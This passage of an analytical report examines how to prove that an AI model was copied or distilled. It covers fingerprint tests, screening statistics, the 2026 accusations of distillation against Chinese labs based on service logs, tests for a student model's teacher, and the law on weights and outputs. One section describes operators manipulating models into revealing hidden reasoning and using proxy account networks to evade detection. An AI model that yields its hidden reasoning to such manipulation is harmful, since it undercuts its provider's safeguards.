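The simplest safeguard is a dated record from before the dispute, such as a sealed copy of the questions. The owner can also publish a timestamped hash of its model, questions and expected answers. The hash reveals none of them, but it would no longer match if the owner changed a word. Without such a record, an accuser can study the suspect model first and then choose evidence that fits it. With Chain & Hash, for example, the accuser could keep rewording its ten questions until two of the assigned replies happened to match the suspect's answers. If each reply had a 1 in 256 chance of matching, that would take about 1,500 attempts.

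A timestamp does not stop the trick with the altered images, because the accuser can prepare them before the competitor's model exists. Liu and colleagues assumed that every accuser had a timestamp, though they knew of no existing model that had one. *iSeal* adds a secret key that the owner keeps outside the model, so a mark passes only if the owner trained the model with that key. But it still depends on the authority that registers the models.

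Alternatively, the judge could choose the questions. This is practical for inherent fingerprints, since the judge doesn't have to act until a dispute arises. For planted marks, the owner would have to go to the judge before every release, even though few models end up in a dispute. The safeguard fails when the evidence is the owner's training data, because the owner could have doctored the data before training. The test with private training images seems to have this weakness, as an owner could reserve images that any good model restores easily.

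A third approach limits what can count as evidence. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) requires the owner to register a target in advance, such as a small logo made of 256 black or white squares. The owner then adjusts a set of test images until its model's responses to them reproduce the logo. The examiner gives the suspect model the same images and counts the wrong squares. A model that responded at random would get 128 wrong, give or take 8. The suspect counts as a copy only if it gets at most 80 wrong, which would happen by chance about once in a billion times.

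*FIT-Print* identified all 48 copies and raised no false alarms in 144 tests of independent models, while five older query tests raised false alarms in 4% to 40%. With only 144 tests, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 2%. The figure of one in a billion applies to random responses, not to an accuser who is trying to cheat. When the researchers tried to cheat, they made almost no progress, but they have no proof that a cleverer attempt would fail. They mostly used small image models, with two early language models as a case study, and do not know whether the method works on image generators, whose output involves chance. The method also depends on a trusted registry, which they say does not exist yet. They suggest a patent office or an AI regulator could run one.

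Finally, the judge can try the evidence on models known not to be copies of the owner's. If the test flags those too, the evidence doesn't show copying. This would expose the altered images, unless the accuser could query the judge's models and choose images that don't cause the test to flag them. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how many claims an accuser can bring, or charging for them. The comparison with uncopied models doesn't work if the owner has no timestamp, because the accuser can then fit the evidence to the suspect's model alone.

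Small image classifiers can be trained quickly as controls. Liu and colleagues took between 11 and 68 minutes to train each one. No court will train a large language model to settle a lawsuit, so the examiner has to use models that other people have published. There are enough of these for popular designs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares Llama 2 7B with three known descendants and with seven models of identical architecture that other developers trained independently.

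An innocent company could also harden its model in advance by training it on adversarial examples. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, this cut the false match from 94% to 32.5%, still above the 29% threshold for Adi's marks, and lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

### Screening thousands of models

Shao and colleagues treat the choice of a suspect as outside the scope of these tests. They say that an owner may notice that another model performs similarly to their own or has the same number of parameters. An owner might prefer to test every available model. PDF took 44 seconds to test a group of four models, so at that rate 10,000 models would take about 30 hours, not counting downloads.

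Suppose an owner does this, and that five of the 10,000 models are true copies. The test catches 90% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of other models. The expected results are

true copies flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

other models flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The owner gets a list of about 104 models, of which 4 or 5 (about 4%) are copies. If the owner sent a lawyer's letter to the developer of each model, about 100 letters would go to innocent developers, and the owner might never hear of the copy that the test missed.

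The same test is much more useful when the owner already suspects one particular model. If q is the probability of copying before the test, the probability after a match is

0.90q / (0.90q + 0.01(1 − q))

Suppose a former employee of the software vendor tells the firm in the hypothetical case that the vendor passed the model to the rival, and the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. If the test finds a match, that probability rises to about 99%. If the firm had given the story only a 10% chance, a match would raise that to 91%. In the screening example q was 5 in 10,000, which is why the probability stayed low even after a match. If the test finds no match, the probability falls from 50% to about 9%, so the firm would have reason to doubt the story but not to dismiss it.

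The calculation works only if the original suspicion and the test rest on separate evidence. If the firm suspected the rival because the two apps gave similar answers, and the test also measures that similarity, the firm is partly counting the same evidence twice.

Screening can still be a sensible first step. The owner could put the 104 models through a different, stricter test, such as matching individual units in the weights, and then look into where the remaining ones came from. The second test removes only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first. If 30 of the models descend from the same public model as the owner's, the second test might well flag all 30 again.

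### Similarity without theft

A common ancestor is probably the most frequent innocent explanation for a resemblance between two models, because many companies build on the same few open-weight models. Mistral started from Llama 2 when it built miqu, so a comparison of weights would have linked miqu to another company's model built on Llama 2, even if neither company had taken anything from the other. An examiner can check for this by comparing the owner's model with other descendants of the same public model. If the suspect model is no closer to the owner's model than those descendants are, the common ancestor is enough to explain the resemblance.

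Shared training data causes errors mainly in tests of behaviour. For that reason, *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models' outputs, recommends using its scores to narrow down a list of candidates. Liu and colleagues give an example from dataset inference, which tests whether a model treats the owner's training images differently from public ones. On one set of images, an independent model scored 90 and a real copy only 73, so no threshold could have separated them correctly.

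Distillation is harder to classify. Two models trained on a third model's answers may share its mistakes even though neither was copied from the other. If a rival trained on answers from the owner's model, the owner may have a complaint for breach of its terms, but not for a stolen file. A test that compares only answers may be unable to tell distillation from copying. If the answers are suspiciously alike but an examiner with access to the weights finds no connection between them, distillation and shared training data both become more likely explanations.

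### What an expert should tell a court

Zhang and colleagues write that their scores are statistical evidence, not definitive proof of ownership or unauthorised reuse. They say that nobody should accuse a company based on the scores alone, and that an examiner should consider them together with licences, development records and other technical evidence. An expert's report should let its readers compare the scores with that other evidence.

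An expert witness should identify the exact versions of the models she compared and say whether she could read the suspect model's weights or only query it. The court also needs to know who chose the questions, when the owner recorded them, and whether she fixed the threshold before she saw the result. For the false accusation rate, she should give the number of unrelated models tested and say how many had the same design, public ancestor or type of training data as the owner's model. A 1% rate measured on models very different from the suspect is weak evidence in this case. She should also give the rate of missed copies for the kind of changes probably made to the suspect model.

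The report should also explain how the owner came to suspect this model. If the owner tested 10,000 models and sued over the best match, the court should know that, and it should know about any tests that found nothing.

The firm's expert should limit her conclusion to what the comparison shows. If the evidence supports it, she could write that the rival's weights almost certainly descend from the firm's clinical model, and that the public model both companies used does not explain the match. Other witnesses should address whether the rival had permission and who gave it the file.

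The rival's own expert should be able to repeat the test, which may require the firm to reveal material it wants to keep secret. For tests based on the order of the training data, Kuditipudi and colleagues note that developers may not want to disclose that data because of copyright liability or competition.

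## What service logs show about competitors who train on a model's outputs

A competitor that distils a model trains on its answers and never has the owner's weights, so comparing the two models' weights will usually not reveal the copying. But the competitor needs many answers to train on, and whoever runs the model can log the requests. In 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI used such logs to accuse Chinese competitors of distillation on a huge scale. Three US security agencies made similar accusations.

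People who accuse a competitor of training on a model's outputs tend to treat three claims as one: that someone broke the provider's terms by collecting the model's answers, that a named company was responsible, and that this company's model owes its abilities to those answers. Service logs can come close to proving the breach, but they provide much less evidence about the resulting model because the training happens on someone else's computers.

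### What a provider can observe

A provider that hosts its own model can record which account sent a request, how the customer paid, when the request arrived, and the text of the prompt and answer. It also sees the IP address, which identifies the internet connection, and other metadata (technical details that accompany the request).

A single request seldom reveals that a competitor is training on a model's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a sample prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might also write. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It found accounts with shared payment methods and matching schedules,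 which looked as if one workload had been split among them.

Some users request output that is more useful for training a model than for ordinary use. Anthropic saw requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer. It also saw requests for Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and a developer can use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Each account can send an unremarkable number of requests. In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 700 per account. On OpenAI's busiest two days, 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, an average of four each. A per-account usage limit would have missed nearly all of those users, so the provider has to look for what the accounts have in common.

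In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. Neither sign is specific to distillation. A shop sorting a million customer reviews also sends repetitive prompts in bulk, and a team sharing one subscription may only be saving money.

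### From accounts to a company

To name a company, the provider has to connect accounts in false names with real people. Anthropic said it did this in February with "high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, details of the computers involved and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. The metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

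For the third company, MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running, and when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch alone would be weak evidence of who was behind the accounts or what they wanted, since many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out. A match with a named researcher is much stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish whether the researcher was working on the company's orders. There is less doubt about that when hundreds of accounts act together.

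The requests themselves may contain the best evidence. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models. Programmers normally show an AI their code when they ask it for help, and that code may contain the names of projects, servers and colleagues. Anthropic did not publish any of the code, but material like this could be the basis for its claims about what happened after the answers left its servers.

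### How resellers and cloud hosts weaken the link

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Companies there can get it through proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic could see the accounts but had no list of the network's customers.

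A provider that attributes a whole network of accounts to one company will blame that company for other people's requests. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Resellers also use API keys (the passwords that programs use) stolen from legitimate businesses, so the registered holder of an account may be a victim.

The networks also spread their requests across cloud companies that host Claude. The host has the records and may not pass prompts and answers to the developer, as with some models on Amazon Bedrock. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a similar problem with aggregators, services that give access to many developers' models and automatically obscure users' identities. The agencies recommend that developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare their records, since each sees only part of a campaign.

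A rival can stay out of the provider's logs by buying answers that other people requested. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. The provider's logs of those conversations would show thousands of unconnected people asking about their own concerns.

Anthropic also accused MiniMax of secretly running a proxy service through a shell company to harvest conversations. It pointed out that the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. That is weak evidence that the service was meant for harvesting, because customers in China don't need a proxy to reach Chinese models. The hidden ownership, if Anthropic is right about it, is harder to explain innocently.

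### The disclosures of 2026

Such suspicions go back at least to 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. That same month, Anthropic published the first detailed accusations against named companies, and by September it had accused four more. The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges.

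| Company | February disclosure | September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
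| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | |

The rows cover periods that differ too much to show which company collected the most per day. The September counts also include different activities. Most of Zhipu's requests asked Claude to tidy up answers Zhipu had already collected. Moonshot's included requests from its own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded these to Claude without telling the customers, who thought the replies came from Kimi. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, and it saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

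Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude grew quickly. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic gave two US senators a figure of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If the later figure of 151 million is right, Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July, unless Anthropic had since traced more of the earlier traffic to it. That average is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

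OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that the company's models produce before a final answer. The operators manipulated the models into repeating this reasoning in a visible form, without breaking into anything. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July and saw the 16,000 matching requests on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

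OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It did not know whether the rest was connected, so the 15,000 users may include some with no link to Moonshot.

The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI has the widest scope. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

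### How far the published evidence goes

Somebody very likely collected answers on a large scale and broke the providers' terms. Using a false name, a stolen payment card or a connection from a country where the service is not sold is a breach whatever the purpose, so a breach does not prove distillation. According to the advisory, MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software work. An engineer who does that from China breaks Anthropic's rules without collecting any training data.

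A high volume of requests is also ambiguous evidence of training. After the letter about Alibaba, Piyush Sharma, the head of a security company, told CyberScoop that with so many requests "the goal was clearly replication". Anthropic's later discovery about Moonshot suggests that a company might instead be using Claude to answer its own paying customers. Extracting hidden reasoning is better evidence of an intention to train, because the reasoning is valuable training material and most customers need only the answer.

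Claims about which companies were responsible are harder to check. Anthropic has published totals, sample prompts and the kinds of clue it used, but not the requests, IP addresses or staff profiles that connected the accounts with a lab. Johnson noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for its attribution, and the company told him it was withholding further details "for security reasons". Publishing the clues would show future operators what to hide, and the logs contain customers' private data. But withholding them leaves outsiders with only the word of the accusers, both of which sell products that compete with the accused companies' models. Anthropic also used its February disclosure to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

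The accused companies could add that a proxy carries requests from different customers, and that nobody outside Anthropic has checked how the company told them apart. But TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs had publicly responded to the February accusations by the time it was written, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. The companies may have stayed silent only because their lawyers advised it.

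The case against Moonshot is stronger than the others because two providers with separate logs accused it, and both described nearly the same method of obtaining hidden reasoning. The two accounts may not be fully independent, because OpenAI has shared information about the incident with an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs and the authorities. Because of this sharing, the advisory may also partly repeat what the companies told the agencies.

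The advisory also has problems. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period stated. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may run without an OpenAI account because OpenAI had published its weights. The entries on these two companies list models and abilities but don't include the logs, documents or intelligence behind them.

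The evidence for the claim about the Chinese government is even weaker. The agencies qualify it with "likely", and the government could have known about the practice without ordering it. Anthropic's findings also make the claim less plausible in one respect. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included surveillance footage loaded by a user whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese army, and work on a Chinese police database. The government would presumably have stopped this if it had known its security data was passing through an American company's servers, though it could still have known about distillation in general.

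### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of US models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The next day, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several researchers called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and said that officials had not justified it. They also objected to the word "theft", since nobody holds copyright in a model's output (the next section covers the law). Others pointed to technical innovations in K3 that Moonshot could not have got from another model's answers.

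Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied jokingly that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days, which he called "Guinness World Record stuff".

Xian's argument is a good answer to the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, because nobody trains a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from nothing in two weeks. It is weaker against the narrower claim in the September advisory, that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data to train K3. A developer can add such data in the last stage of training, when the model already exists and needs only thousands or millions of good examples. Xian also left out the earlier access to Fable in June. Freifeld reported that Anthropic disabled Fable after the US Commerce Department imposed restrictions on 12 June, so people had been able to use it for a short time before that. Moonshot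 could also have been learning from older Claude models for much longer.

The evidence published since then does not settle the matter. Anthropic has logs that would show how much Fable data Moonshot took, but its September account described the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it described in any detail was Zhipu's, which Zhipu gave up. OpenAI's accusation does not fit K3 well either, because the requests peaked nine days after K3's launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already declined in July to confirm that K3 was distilled.

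How much a lab could gain depends partly on the amount of text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* supposes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February come to between 164 and 410 billion tokens:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion

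DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to at most about 4 billion tokens. Huawei said it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, so even the larger total is only about 3% of that model's training text. The percentage understates the effect, because a short final phase of training on excellent examples can greatly change a model's behaviour. Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and independent work from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its report gives no figures. The report also states that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. That may well be true, but it doesn't show how good those models would have been without the transcripts.

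Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios himself argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. That view is hard to reconcile with the advisory's claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, since several of those companies have produced strong models for more than a year. Both could be true if the companies have to keep collecting new answers from the models they distill.

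Some critics accept the facts but object to how the US judges them. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) compared the advisory with a brief that the US Department of Justice had filed about a week earlier in the copyright case between OpenAI and the New York Times. The department argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and that having to license everything would make training impossible. Klaassen sees no consistent reason to let an American company train on a newspaper's articles without permission but call it a malicious attack when a Chinese company trains on the American model's answers. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary on the White House's April memo, interpreted the policy as an attempt to keep AI access and competition in line with American interests.

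The newspaper's articles were on the web, while the accused companies allegedly used false identities, stolen cards and tricks to extract reasoning that the provider had hidden. That difference would justify Anthropic in closing the accounts, although publishers say that AI companies ignored their terms too. But it concerns only how the companies got the answers, so it is no reason to think that training on them would be wrong if a company had obtained them honestly. The US government would need another reason to object to that training, such as national security, and it should then give that reason and stop calling the answers stolen property.

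### Testing a model for traces of its teacher

An outsider who cannot see the logs may still be able to examine the student, the model trained on the answers. It helps to have an older version of the same model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that without one, the usual measures often pick the wrong teacher. They collected answers from several possible teachers and calculated the student's average loss on each set. Loss is a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, so a lower loss means a better fit. They then subtracted the result from the older version's loss:

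score = (older version's loss) − (student's loss)

Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers is 0.85 for the older version and 0.60 for the student. On teacher B's answers, it is 0.55 and 0.45. The student assigns B's answers a higher probability, but so did the older version, probably because B writes in a plain and predictable way. The score is the drop in loss from the older version to the student, which is 0.25 for A and 0.10 for B, so A is the more likely teacher.

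To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from four small models, three teachers and two sets of questions, and kept the 19 that had improved. Using the score, they identified the right teacher out of four candidates every time. Using plain loss, they identified it for 29% of the students of Llama 3.3 and none of the students of Qwen3 or GPT-OSS. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The method was also nearly perfect on public models whose developers had named their teacher, including six that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

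It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues compare the candidates on two separate sets of questions and accept a match only if the same candidate ranks first both times, each time beating the runner-up by more than a threshold set on known examples. The method ranked DeepSeek's R1 first among the candidates for Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Training on R1's outputs would not be a breach, since DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation.

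One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such a test, but the researchers have published their code. More importantly, they state that the test assumes a single teacher, used in the final stage of training, and an older version of the model that had not learned from that teacher. The examiner must also obtain the probabilities that both versions assign to a chosen text.

Other tests need less information. *SCOUT*, the method in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), compares only the text that the student and the candidate teachers produce now. It uses syntax, meaning the order of nouns, verbs and other kinds of words, and it allows the examiner to conclude that no candidate fits. The researchers tried it on public models that other groups had made by further training models distilled from R1. The signature persisted even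 in one line of models that don't write text from left to right. For image generators, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data.

Kimi K3 would be a difficult case for the method of Rawat and colleagues, even though its weights are public. The natural older version to compare it with is Kimi K2.5, but Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting Claude's answers before February 2026, so K2.5 may have been trained on them too. The change between the two versions would then look smaller than it should. The advisory also names 18 models that Moonshot supposedly distilled, many of them from the same families, but the test assumes a single teacher.

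An examiner comparing Moonshot's model with Claude should download the model's weights rather than query Moonshot's own service. Anthropic alleges that the service forwarded requests to Claude for a time. If the service was doing so during the comparison, its answers would closely resemble Claude's because Claude had written them.

Even a clear trace of Claude in K3's weights could have a lawful origin. People post Claude's answers across the web, so any developer that collects web pages will collect some of them. Moonshot might also have trained on an openly licensed model that had learned from Claude. The trace also would not show how much K3 had gained from Claude's answers. Measuring that would require retraining K3 without the disputed answers and comparing the two models, and only Moonshot has the data to do this.

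## Which legal rights cover a model and its outputs

Proof of copying or distillation gives the owner a remedy only if the other side violated one of the owner's legal rights. Suppose the firm in the hypothetical case can prove that the rival runs the firm's weights and that one of the vendor's employees sold them. The firm's contract with the vendor does not bind the rival, so the firm needs copyright, trade secret law or some other right it can enforce without a contract, and each of these has gaps.

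### Whom a contract binds

To win a contract claim, an owner generally has to show that the other side agreed to a term and that breaking it caused a loss. Agreement is easy to prove against an employee or vendor who signed a contract. For people who use a model online, it may depend on whether the site showed them a link to its terms or made them click to accept. Most US courts hold visitors to a website's terms if the site gave them reasonable notice, according to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). At the time, ChatGPT's home page displayed a link to its terms, Anthropic made users accept its terms before opening an account, and Meta made users click to agree to its terms to download Llama.

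Someone who downloads a leaked model has usually not agreed to any terms. The people who downloaded miqu from Hugging Face, for example, never dealt with Mistral, and any promises Mistral's customer had made bound only that customer. The same problem arises with openly published models, because people often re-upload them with the licence changed or missing.

Outputs are even harder to protect by contract. The users whose conversations SenseTime allegedly bought from data vendors may have accepted Anthropic's terms, but SenseTime did not accept them by buying the data. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies generally let customers share what a model writes, so the original users may not have broken any terms either. US courts have sometimes enforced restrictions on a piece of software against its next owner, but text from ChatGPT comes with no such restrictions attached.

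### Conditions and promises

Suppose a public licence lets anyone copy a model's weights but requires them to display its name. If the display is a condition, the permission lasts only while the user meets that condition. A company that hides the name is copying without permission, and the owner can sue it for copyright infringement. If the display is a promise, which US lawyers call a covenant, the company keeps its permission and the owner can sue only for breach of contract. The difference matters most against people who never agreed to the licence, because a promise binds only the person who made it, while anyone who copies a copyrighted work needs permission.

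In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court enforced conditions of this kind in an open-source software licence. But an owner can't turn every term into a condition by calling it one. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court required a connection between the term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. A duty to keep a notice on every copy probably has that connection, but a ban on sending spam probably doesn't, so the owner could enforce the ban only as a promise.

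All of this assumes that copyright covers the weights. If the law lets anyone copy them without a licence, the owner can't stop the copying by withdrawing permission, and the licence is at most a contract with the people who accepted it. The naming rules in Moonshot's and MiniMax's licences, and even the notice requirement in Apache 2.0, would then be much weaker than they look.

### The case against copyright in weights

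US copyright protects original expression by a human author, but not a procedure, process, system or method of operation, however the author describes it. Henderson and Lemley think model weights probably fail both tests.

The developer chooses the training data, the architecture and the training method, but an automated process then sets the model's billions of weights. The US Copyright Office similarly compares a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the machine determines how they are carried out, and it refuses to register the result as the user's work. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer who picks training data has no more control over a particular weight than a user has over a particular word in the model's answer.

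They also see weights as functional. Weights tell a computer which multiplications to perform, and nobody reads them for what they express. In the US chapter of Chambers' legal guide *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, the law firm Sidley Austin also considers weights unlikely to qualify for copyright, and adds that by mid-2026 no US decision had squarely established copyright in them.

The best counter-argument is an analogy to ordinary software. Copying a compiled program infringes copyright, even though the program is a string of ones and zeros that people can't read and that exists only to make a machine do something. Someone who downloads leaked weights also copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original.

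An owner claiming copyright in a model's weights could compare training to photography. A camera records every point of the picture automatically, but the photographer owns the copyright because of choices about subject, light and angle. Developers also make choices when they train a model, and they discard runs that turn out badly. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a photographer can see those choices in the picture, while a developer could not say which choice produced a particular weight.

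The owner has a stronger argument on the second test. The experiments with shuffled units showed that many different arrangements of the numbers give exactly the same answers, so the model's function does not determine the contents of the file. Copyright protects software partly because programmers can write the same function in many ways. However, the arrangement in a model arises by chance, so this argument helps only an owner who has already identified a human author.

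Some owners might claim copyright in the training data instead. A person who selects and arranges material creatively can own a copyright in the collection, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that scraping most of the internet and filtering it automatically is creative enough. They also doubt that a model resembles its data closely enough to count as a version of it. An owner that wrote some of the training texts could argue that the model has memorised them, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the texts. Large developers probably won't want to make that argument, because authors are making it against them in court. The firm with the clinical model would have less to lose if it had written its own training cases, but it would need to show that the model could reproduce them.

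### The code around the weights

Copyright in hand-written software is much more secure than copyright in weights. Models usually come with code to run them, configuration files and documentation. Llama3-V's developers, for example, copied the MiniCPM team's code as well as its model. A team in that position could sue over the code without proving that anyone owns the weights.

A claim over code is useful mainly against careless copiers, because a careful one can take only the weights and run them with somebody else's program. Henderson and Lemley point out that programs for running models are fairly simple and largely interchangeable. If the owner designed the weights to work only with its own program, the copier could write a compatible one. The US Supreme Court's decision in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), which allowed Google to reuse parts of a software interface, would help the copier defend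 that.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU copyright law protects a computer program if it is the author's own intellectual creation. In the EU chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), Sidley Austin calls copyright in weights doubtful because they ordinarily come from computation rather than a person's free and creative choices. The EU's highest court has not ruled that copyright covers them. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* raises the same difficulty but mentions a possible reply, that the law doesn't limit the forms in which a program can be expressed.

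The EU also has a database right, which the US lacks. It protects substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting data and does not require creativity. A company's spending on training may not count, because in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* the court excluded money spent on creating the data, and training creates the weights. EU law also defines a database as a collection of independent items, while a single weight means nothing without the others. The right may fit a carefully checked training dataset much better than the model.

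UK law offers owners their best copyright argument. When a computer generates a work without a human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, as Chambers' *What now for creatives, rightsholders and AI businesses in the UK* explains. A developer that organises a training run seems to fit that description.

The weights would also have to be a literary work, which in UK law includes computer programs. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that an artificial neural network is a "program for a computer" because it is a set of instructions for manipulating data. The Court of Appeal had earlier reached that view about the weights and biases in particular, according to Mondaq's *Emotional Perception*.

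Those rulings concern patents, and a judge in a copyright case could define a program differently. The owner would also have to show that a work without a human author can be original, and section 9(3) gives little guidance on this. The protection may also be abolished. Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* quotes the government's March 2026 proposal to remove it for lack of evidence of its value, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI assistance.

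European courts also disagree about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and so reproduced them in their parameters. The High Court in London, however, found that the weights of Stability AI's image generator stored patterns and not the training images. If the Munich court is right, someone who downloads leaked weights in Germany might infringe the songwriters' rights even if the developer has no rights in the weights.

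### Copyright in the answers

A distiller copies a model's answers, and the owner's claim to those is even weaker. In the Copyright Office's example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user gets such a poem, but the software determines the rhymes and the words, so nobody is the author. If a long and inventive prompt did create a copyright, it would belong to the user who wrote it.

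Most developers have also assigned to users any rights they might have in outputs. The OpenAI terms that Henderson and Lemley examined assign to the user all of the company's rights in the output, "if any". Anthropic's terms did the same, but only if the user complied with them. A distiller who broke those terms might therefore not receive Anthropic's rights in the output, though Anthropic probably had none under US law. Section 9(3) could give a different result in the UK, but a court would have to decide whether the user or the developer had made the arrangements for a particular answer.

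### When copyright law blocks a contract

US copyright law can also defeat a contract claim. Contracts fall under state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. This can happen even if copyright does not protect the material, since Congress may have intended to leave it free for anyone to use.

US courts disagree about when a contract creates a right equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an ordinary two-party contract does not, and many other courts have followed it. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in a 2022 case between Genius, a song lyrics website, and Google. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. It claimed instead that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. The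 court found that this contract claim was in substance an attempt to control copying.

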